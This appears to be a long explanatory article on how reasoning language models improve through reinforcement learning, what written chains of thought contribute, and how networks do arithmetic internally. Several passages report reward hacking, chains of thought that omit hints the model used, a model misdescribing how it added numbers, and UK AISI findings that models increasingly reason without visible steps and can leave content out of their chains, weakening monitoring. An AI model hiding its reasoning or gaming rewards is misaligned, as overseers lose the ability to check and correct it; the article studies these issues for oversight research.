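Researchers can test more cleanly for new abilities by controlling what a model knows before reinforcement learning begins. They can teach it two operations separately and withhold every problem that needs both. Yuan and colleagues did this in 2025 with functions f and g, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach models to compute f(g(x)). *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3×7+5. After reinforcement learning,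 models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using expressions with new structures, though they remained weak at some deeply nested ones.

Other experiments found much smaller gains. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of math problems, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had seen some two-part examples during supervised fine-tuning. Without those examples, the model learned nothing from the longer chains, even though it had each skill they required.

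Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers an explanation for the disagreement and illustrates it with a small experiment on five-digit strings. The experiment uses two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu trained three small models until they could do each operation almost perfectly, but showed them no sequences that mixed the two. None solved any of 150 mixed test problems in 64 attempts each.

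After identical reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved nothing. The third, Gemma-3-1B, went from 0 to 48% with one attempt. Qu found that, before the training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few accidental successes were apparently enough to start its improvement. The other two models needed help. After Qu showed one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 examples of mixed sequences, it solved 6% of the test problems with one attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%, so the training did more than make its existing successes reliable.

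The formula for the advantage explains this. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero, so the training doesn't help even a model that knows the individual operations. Qu therefore distinguishes three situations. A model that already finds whole solutions will mostly become more reliable. A model that has the parts but rarely combines them can gain an ability, provided it sometimes succeeds by accident or sees a few examples. A model that lacks some of the parts usually needs other training first. Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested were probably in the first situation, since they solved most of the problems given enough attempts. Qu concedes that no one has yet shown that measuring the separate skills predicts more than counting whole solutions does.

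Two further results fit this account. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model still partway through its basic training on text, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Fine-tuning the same model on worked solutions also raised pass@32, but reinforcement learning after that step lowered it slightly. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined together. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

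The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it could not before, but that much of the improvement on standard benchmarks comes from reliably solving problems the model could already solve occasionally. Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the largest models and longest training runs.

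### Subjects without an answer key

The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can mark millions of attempts consistently and with little compute. Many other subjects have no such check. One of NVIDIA's training sets pairs requests such as "Write an essay about machine learning" with conditions such as having three paragraphs. A program can check the number of paragraphs but not the quality of the essay.

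Companies can train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, and use its scores as rewards. Guo and colleagues did this for general requests but avoided it for reasoning problems, because a model under training can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. They used preference scores for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because they had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Researchers are also looking for ways to train models without a checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes learning from expert demonstrations, and *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer.

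Whether training on checkable problems also improves a model elsewhere is a separate question, and R1's intermediate versions give some evidence. AlpacaEval 2.0 in this table measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to open-ended requests:

| Version of R1 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on a small set of examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
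| After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 70.7% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with preference scores added | 79.8% | 71.5% | 87.6% |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score by 15 points, but the science and open-ended scores by only about 5 each. The large improvement in open-ended replies came in the last stage, when DeepSeek rewarded the model for them directly. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous replies from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some tasks that mainly involved writing. Transfer can be limited even between neighbouring subjects. Wen and colleagues suggest that their trained model did not improve on Minerva because it had practised only on mathematics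 problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics and answers in freer forms.

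## What the written steps do

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers in the requested format, but did not require the intermediate steps to be true or even relevant. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at Anthropic and New York University, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages models to describe their reasoning faithfully. Yet models do much better with the steps than without them. The steps might help because of their content, or only because the model runs more forward passes before it answers.

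### Why writing adds computing power

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but a result the model writes down can re-enter at the first layer in the next pass. A network with 60 layers can therefore do a calculation with far more than 60 stages if it writes down intermediate results.

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. For 10110100, a model can write the parity so far after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. At each step it needs only the last parity it wrote and the next bit, and it flips the parity if that bit is 1. A model that must answer without writing steps has to combine all the bits inside its layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 3 layers for 8 bits, 10 for about 1,000 and 20 for about a million. A long enough string will need more layers than the network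 has.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add to an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the question, n:

| Written steps | If n = 1,000 | What the network can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
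| Logarithmic | About 10 | At most slightly more, with no known example of a problem that benefits |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Also anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as tracking parity |
| Polynomial | For n², 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claim that a linear number of steps adds a new ability depends on a standard conjecture about circuits. The results also describe what a network could do with ideal parameters, which training may not find.

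Parity doesn't prove that a model needs to write, because there is a shortcut. One layer can count all the ones at once, and the network then only has to tell whether the count is even. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem with no known shortcut of this kind. It amounts to tracking a twenty-sided die, which can sit in 60 positions, through a list of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so counting them doesn't help. Small networks that learned to write the position after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written positions with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among 60 positions would give. Networks that learned to answer without writing could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

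### How far models get without writing

This theory is about questions that grow without limit, but most questions people ask are short. In June 2026 Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how much models can do without writing a chain of thought (CoT). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would need for each question. Some of these times came from human trials, and others were estimates by the model Claude Opus 4.7. They used these times and the models' scores to calculate a time horizon for each model, as METR does.

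The result for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. A second measure was the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needs to solve a question. By that measure, GPT-5.5 can solve questions without written steps that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

The horizon without written steps has doubled about every 373 days, with a wide uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. The horizon with written steps, measured on software tasks, has doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. The trends separated after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, most gains since then have come from reasoning that models write out, not from more reasoning in a single pass. The comparison is rough because the two trends come from different kinds of task. The three-minute figure is also a minimum, since reasoning models don't normally answer immediately and might do better with other prompts.

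Some newer models can do much more without written steps. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider weakening of the properties that let people oversee AI systems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The earlier models that AISI tested reached about 6 minutes at most. These figures are estimates of difficulty in mathematics only, so they don't continue the trend that Ward and colleagues measured, but the increase is large.

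Open reasoning models, which outsiders can experiment on, still rely heavily on the chain. He and colleagues let four of these models finish their chains, then replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and one model, Qwen3-32B, lost 82 points on AIME 2024.

But putting the sentences of a chain in random order lowered scores by at most 4.5 points. A proof in random order makes little sense, so the models must mostly have been finding the answer in the finished chain and copying it. In support of this, when Qwen3-32B could see only the first half of its chain, it got 33% of the AIME problems right, and 38% of those half-chains already contained the answer. Erasing a whole chain therefore shows that the model needed it, but not which steps helped it reach the answer.

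### Dots in place of words

Written steps can help through more than their meaning, since even meaningless tokens improved results on two tasks in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). The paper trained a tiny language model, with 34 million parameters. In one task, the model sees a list such as 01, 10, 73, 27 and must say whether any three entries add up to zero in every digit, dropping carries. The answer here is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1+7+2 = 10 and 0+3+7 = 10, which both leave 0 when the carry is dropped. The model learned to do this perfectly when a row of dots stood between the question and the answer. Without the dots it failed, even with five times as many training steps. On the other task it reached 94% with dots and again failed without them.

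The dots themselves carry no information, but each one gives the network another place to calculate. At one dot it can add 10 and 73, at another 10 and 27, and in the next layer it can check whether any entry in the list completes one of these sums. Extra dots let the network do more calculations in parallel, but they can't replace a step that depends on the result of an earlier one. This is why filler didn't help the networks that had to follow the die.

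The network learned to use dots only when its training included examples in which the sums of pairs were written out in a similar side-by-side layout. Examples with more natural, step-by-step working were not enough. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on common benchmarks.

Some larger models have since become able to benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave the open model DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and told it to answer directly. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% when they put filler before the answer. The gain was much smaller, from 21% to 24%, when the model had to recall two facts and add them, as in "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon".

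To see what the model was calculating, the researchers also converted its internal state at each dot into the tokens it most resembled. A second language model then picked out the likely intermediate values, with 82% to 94% accuracy. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two facts wrong, both facts were usually present but their total was missing. To check whether the model used these hidden values, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal state at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the answer 35% of the time, though the model gave the other system's exact answer only 6% of the time. A model can thus do several steps of calculation while its visible text is a row of dots. The values appeared in the same order as in a single pass without dots but were spread over more positions, which fits the view that dots add width.

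### Search records from the wrong maze

A chain can also look like reasoning but have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, because a program can check every step of a search through a maze. They trained networks from scratch on 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, a record of how a standard route-finding algorithm called A* searched it, and a correct path. For one network, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

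| Training examples | Correct paths | Valid search records among the correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths and correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning then raised the scores of the two networks that wrote records. The one trained on the wrong records stayed ahead, with 99.5% against 89.6%, but it still never wrote a valid record. A similar experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, gave broadly the same result.

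This is good evidence that correct steps can help without teaching the network the algorithm behind them. In a separate test, a network trained on correct records found paths in 68% of mazes like those it had trained on but in only 16% of mazes that needed the longest searches, although A* would have solved them all.

The experiment is less informative about whether models use the steps they write, because the researchers changed the networks' training data. The steps test requires changing the steps of a trained model and observing its answer. A network trained only on irrelevant records gains nothing by reading them, and it may use the extra positions much as the small network of Pfau and colleagues used dots. A network trained on correct steps may still depend on them. For example, when Nadgir and colleagues inserted errors into the working of their equation-solving model, the errors carried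 through to its answers.

### Steps that make no difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, applied the steps test to one step at a time. They cut off a model's chain after a given step, added "The final result is" and recorded the probability of the answer that the model had reached with its full chain. Then they made small changes to the numbers in the step and recorded the probability again. A step might seem useless only because earlier steps already contain the same information, so they repeated the comparison with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well. The score of a step is the average size of the two changes:

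score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is then ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, a model's chain contained a correct check, but the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from altered numbers earlier in the chain.

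The score probably exaggerates how many steps are useless. It measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately afterward, so a step that sets up a method may score near zero if the method affects the answer only ten lines later. Later steps did score higher on average, which fits this explanation. MATH problems are also fairly easy for large current models, which may need few of the steps they write. The share of decorative steps could be lower on harder problems.

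Zhao and colleagues also removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from finished chains and found that accuracy barely fell. This proves little by itself, because a finished chain often contains the answer and the model can copy it. In a more convincing follow-up, they trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened chains. It then wrote 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right. At least for these problems, a good part of the original text was unnecessary.

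### Hints that the steps leave out

Even a step that affects the answer may not show why the model chose that answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and repeats their method. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a comment that the user believes the answer is C. Other hints placed the answer in data attached to the question or in a visual pattern. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

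Young ran the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The share of chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. These percentages are approximate, because it isn't always clear whether a chain acknowledges a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints considerably more often than other language models.

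Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Suppose a model reads that a Stanford professor favours C, writes an argument for C without mentioning the professor, and answers C because of that argument. The chain omits the original cause but still leads to the answer, so it passes the steps test. Zaman and Srivastava examined chains from three small models that had followed a hint without mentioning it. In many settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%.

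They also sampled the same question repeatedly. With the professor hint, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of 16 chains. They take this as a sign that a single chain often lacks room for everything that mattered. But extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the attached data or a visual pattern, and a person who wants to know why a model gave an answer usually has only one chain to read. The objection is right about what the hint tests measure, but that doesn't make the chain a reliable account of the model's reasons. One model even misdescribed how it had added two numbers.

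### When a model has to write

The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that failures found in small open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones. That is a fair objection to the maze experiment and the first study of dots, but a weaker one to the later work on dots and the study of decorative steps, which included models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

A more specific reply is that whether a model can use a hint without mentioning it depends on how much calculation the hint requires. Following a hint that says "the answer is C" takes almost none, so the model can do it without writing anything. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a model needs more calculation than fits in a single pass, it has to write the calculation down, where a reader can find it. They tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain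 monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models from several companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them followed simple hints to wrong answers, often without mentioning the hints. When the models had to work out the hinted answer from a rule, unmentioned use of the hint fell to about the level of chance for most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints, but it almost always said that it was using them.

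The harder hints may instead have had less influence because having to reason about a hint openly makes a model less inclined to follow it. The experiment can't distinguish this from an inability to work out the hint silently. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out the working for hints they could have solved without it. That is reassuring about current models, but further training could remove this habit.

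Models also differ in how much they need to write. Most of the 11 models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from them. If a model can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without visible steps, fewer tasks will require it to write them out. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their chains of thought. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

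## How a network adds and multiplies internally

A model that answers 36 + 59 without writing out steps does the sum inside its layers. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks calculate internally, have examined such sums closely because the questions are short and a computer can check every answer. Most of this work used small open models released between 2021 and 2024, which are far weaker than today's best.

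### From digits to tokens

The software that splits text into tokens also splits numbers, in ways that vary by model. For Google's Gemma models, every digit is a token. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, the software groups digits in threes from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found strong signs that Claude Opus 4.1 also uses groups of three, and that Gemini 2.5 uses single digits.

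Splitting numbers into three-digit tokens from the left obscures place value. The number 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 1234 becomes 123 and 4. The token 123 stands for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230 in the second, so the network has to take the length of the whole number into account. Models sometimes misalign two long numbers when adding them. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 were most often off by three places, the width of a full token, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, which leave no short token at the end. However, models that use single-digit tokens made more of these errors overall.

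Tokens also determine how much of the answer the model must produce in one forward pass. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a token for every number up to 999, so it must produce the 402 in 147 + 255 = 402 in one pass. Gemma produces the 4, the 0 and the 2 in separate passes.

### Writing the first digit first

In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries to the tens. That raises the tens from 9 to 10, and another 1 carries to the hundreds. A pupil working from right to left finds both carries before writing the hundreds digit, but a model writes that digit first. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, one short of a carry, so whether the first digit should be 3 or 4 depends on the units. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, which gives a carry whatever the units are.

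Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look one column ahead to predict a carry, and guess when that column doesn't settle it. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the first digit of a three-digit answer, the researchers could recover the last digit from the networks' internal states less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% by guessing. Both models had particular trouble with the first digit when the tens added up to 9. Llama holds all three digits at once, but it showed the same weakness at the boundary between two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, for example, a carry from the tens has to pass through a hundreds column that adds up to 9 to reach the next token.

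The paper calculates that this rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% it measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so a model that guessed in those cases would be right only 95% of the time. Gemma did better, so it probably also makes some use of the units. The location of the errors is better evidence for the rule than the match between the percentages.

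Adding more numbers makes the problem worse because the carry can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the units add up to 21, so 2 carries to the tens. The tens add up to 28, and the carried 2 makes 30, so 3 carries to the hundreds and the answer is 901. A model that missed the carry from the units would begin its answer with 8. With four numbers, the carry to the hundreds depends on the units whenever the tens add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts.

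Newer and larger models have the same trouble. When Claude Opus 4.1 got a long sum wrong, the cause was usually a carry at a column that totalled 9 or 10. These errors can be avoided within the transformer design. A network could work out every carry before it writes anything, and a model that wrote the units digit first would not need to look ahead for carries.

### Two paths to 95

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. It found two sets of calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit as if from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

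When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no such procedure in the calculation they had traced. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating its training text, but developed its way of adding during training without a description to copy. The example shows that a fluent, correct explanation of how to add can still be a false account of what the network did. It doesn't show that a model ignores steps it writes before answering, because this explanation came after the answer.

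The entry for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no sum. In a list of citations, the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 entry with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model had to recognise that the citation called for addition, which a memorised list of sums would not explain.

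The researchers traced the calculation through a more readable network that they had trained to imitate parts of Claude. Because this replacement only approximates the original, interventions such as the one on the journal year are important evidence that Claude itself works in the same way.

### Numbers on circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers internally, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found that the networks place each number on several circles. On a circle of period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point, as 3:00 and 15:00 do on a clock face. On a circle of period 2, all even numbers share one point and all odd numbers share the opposite point. The networks also place numbers on circles of period 5 and 100, and on a straight line that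 represents size. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Their sum is 504°, or one full turn plus 144°, which is the position of 4. The circle of period 2 gives "even", the circle of period 5 gives 4, and the circle of period 100 gives 14. The last circle could identify the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 14 into 13 or 15. The circle of period 2 helps rule out those neighbours because they are half a turn away from 14 on it.

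The researchers checked whether GPT-J uses these shapes by replacing its internal state for a number with the position the helix predicts. This restored the model's preference for the right answer about 86% as well as the real state did. The helix described numbers less well in some other tasks, including division and multiplying by 1.5, so the networks probably represent numbers in other ways too. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports a split like the one in Claude, where large circles mostly give the approximate size of the answer and small ones give exact properties such as whether it is even.

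*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such a mechanism is general. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months themselves on a circle of 12 and could have moved six places around it. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model usually answered 14 (or, oddly, 114) and never a month. Copying the same part from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February.

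Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the network's 18th layer. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from its layer's input. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 deal with odd and even, and switching off those two shifted the model's predictions towards the numbers on either side of the right answer.

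The same neurons handle months, weekdays and hours. When the model got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had often still computed the right sum. The researchers recovered the correct total, here 30, in 63% of their interventions. In those cases, the mistake came in converting the total back to a month. The researchers could change the model's answers by moving numbers around the circles, but only by exaggerating the circles tenfold. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a companion article from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete. Further training seems to build on the same circles, since *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuning the model sharpened them.

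### Many small rules, or one method

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe much the same networks as using a "bag of heuristics". In their example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even result or a particular remainder when the result is divided by 5. Each neuron has only a small effect, but 158 fits all the active patterns, so its probability rises the most. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and the researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

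Another account is that a separate group of neurons produces each digit of the answer. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B the sum 347 + 231 and replaced the activity of its "units" neurons with their activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed from 578 to 573. Such replacements worked in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, and less often in the larger Llama 3 70B. When the units activity came from a sum that required a carry, the last digit usually changed but no 1 was carried to the tens, so the network seems to handle carries elsewhere.

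These accounts cover different sums but many of the same models:

| Account | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two paths (*Circuit Tracing*) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Adding two-digit numbers |
| Helices (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly adding numbers up to 99 |
| Many rules (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | All four operations |
| Digit circuits (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, mostly without carries |
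| Shared addition neurons (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Sums, months, weekdays and hours |

The overlap suggests that these accounts largely describe the same machinery. A neuron that responds to even results is a rule in one account, part of the circle of period 2 in another and part of the units circuit in a third. *Modular Arithmetic* reports a small check in which the rules tended to match the circuits. A neuron for results from 900 to 999, for instance, belonged to the hundreds circuit. In every account, the network works out several properties of the answer in parallel rather than going through the columns from right to left.

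They differ more on how much of the network is involved. Feucht and colleagues needed 28 neurons in one layer, while the digit circuits of Llama 3 8B include about 60% of the neurons in an average layer. Swapping part of such a large group is an imprecise test, and many of those neurons may contribute little.

### Why the middle digits of a product are hard

In addition, each column contains one digit from each number. In multiplication, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. The product 347 × 258 = 89,526 shows how these products accumulate:

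| Column | Products of digits | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×8 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| Tens | 4×8 + 7×5 | 67 | 5 | 72 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 3×8 + 4×5 + 7×2 | 58 | 7 | 65 | 5 |
| Thousands | 3×5 + 4×2 | 23 | 6 | 29 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 3×2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The last digit depends on a single product, and a rough estimate usually gives the first. The middle digit, 5, depends on the three products in its own column and, through the carries, on the three in the columns to its right. Replacing 258 with 257 changes that digit from 5 to 1. This helps explain why a wrong answer can begin and end correctly, as o1's eight-digit one did.

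In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers. The network wrote the units digit first, so it didn't have to foresee carries. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% of products completely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It had learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle. A 12-layer network did no better.

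The same two-layer network reached 100% when the researchers trained it with written steps and gradually removed them. At first each example included the working, such as 48 + 360 = 408 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the examples, they removed a few more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. By then the network did the calculation internally. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results it needed for each column. It also represented digits by whether they were odd or even and by their place on a circle of period 5, as larger language models do.

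So the two-layer network had enough capacity, but ordinary training had failed to find the method. Bai and colleagues found that training got stuck once the easy digits were right, before the network had connected the middle digits to all the products they depend on. They therefore also trained the network to predict the running total for each column of the answer, which is 65 for the hundreds column above. That number contains both the digit to write (5) and the carry (6). With this extra target, and no written steps at any stage, the network reached 99%.

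The paper's title overstates these results. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning, so ordinary training doesn't always fail. Their remedy also requires someone to know in advance which intermediate result matters, which is easy for multiplication but not for most problems.

### Errors that preserve odd and even

Wrong answers are less direct evidence of how a network calculates. In long additions, a wrong digit is often off by one because the network has misjudged a carry. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) looked for this pattern in multiplication by giving five small models 16,991 problems, from single digits up to three digits times four, to answer immediately. Errors did not cluster around near-carries as they do in addition. One reason may be that carries vary so much in multiplication. In 99 × 99,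 for example, the tens column carries 17 into the hundreds.

Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even like the right one 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits match. If the right digit is 6, for example, the model tends to write 4 or 8 rather than 5 or 7. Its wrong answers were also only 1.1% away from the right ones on average. In the highest columns of the largest products, though, most errors were off by one.

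This would make sense if the model tracked the parity of the tens digit more reliably than the exact digit. A circle of period 2 could track only the parity of the whole number. A circle of period 20 would be more useful, since the remainder after division by 20 determines both the last digit and whether the tens digit is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues found a circle of period 20 in a Llama model, but the Llama model in this study preserved parity only 45% of the time, about as often as chance. The Gemma model did the same, and two other Qwen models were in between at 68% to 70%. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside any of the networks, so their explanation is still a hypothesis. Preserving parity also doesn't make a model more accurate, since the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B did it less often but got more products right.

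### Is it an algorithm?

These mechanisms do fairly well on the procedure test when the wording changes. Llama uses the same neurons for "6 + 8" and "six months after August", and Claude uses the same table entry for a sum and a date of publication. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve sums they have seen.

Adding angles is exact in principle, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of sums of two numbers below 100 right. But models do worse when a column adds up to 9, which should not affect an algorithm's accuracy. If *The Lookahead Limitation* is right, the models lack part of the procedure for these sums and fill the gap with a guess.

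The mechanisms above fail most clearly on large numbers. The school method repeats one small step for each column, so a pupil who can add three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit ones. The mechanisms repeat no such step within a forward pass, so a network with circles up to period 100 and circuits for units, tens and hundreds can't extend them to a fourth column on demand. Unlike a pocket calculator, the models also become less reliable well before they reach their limit.

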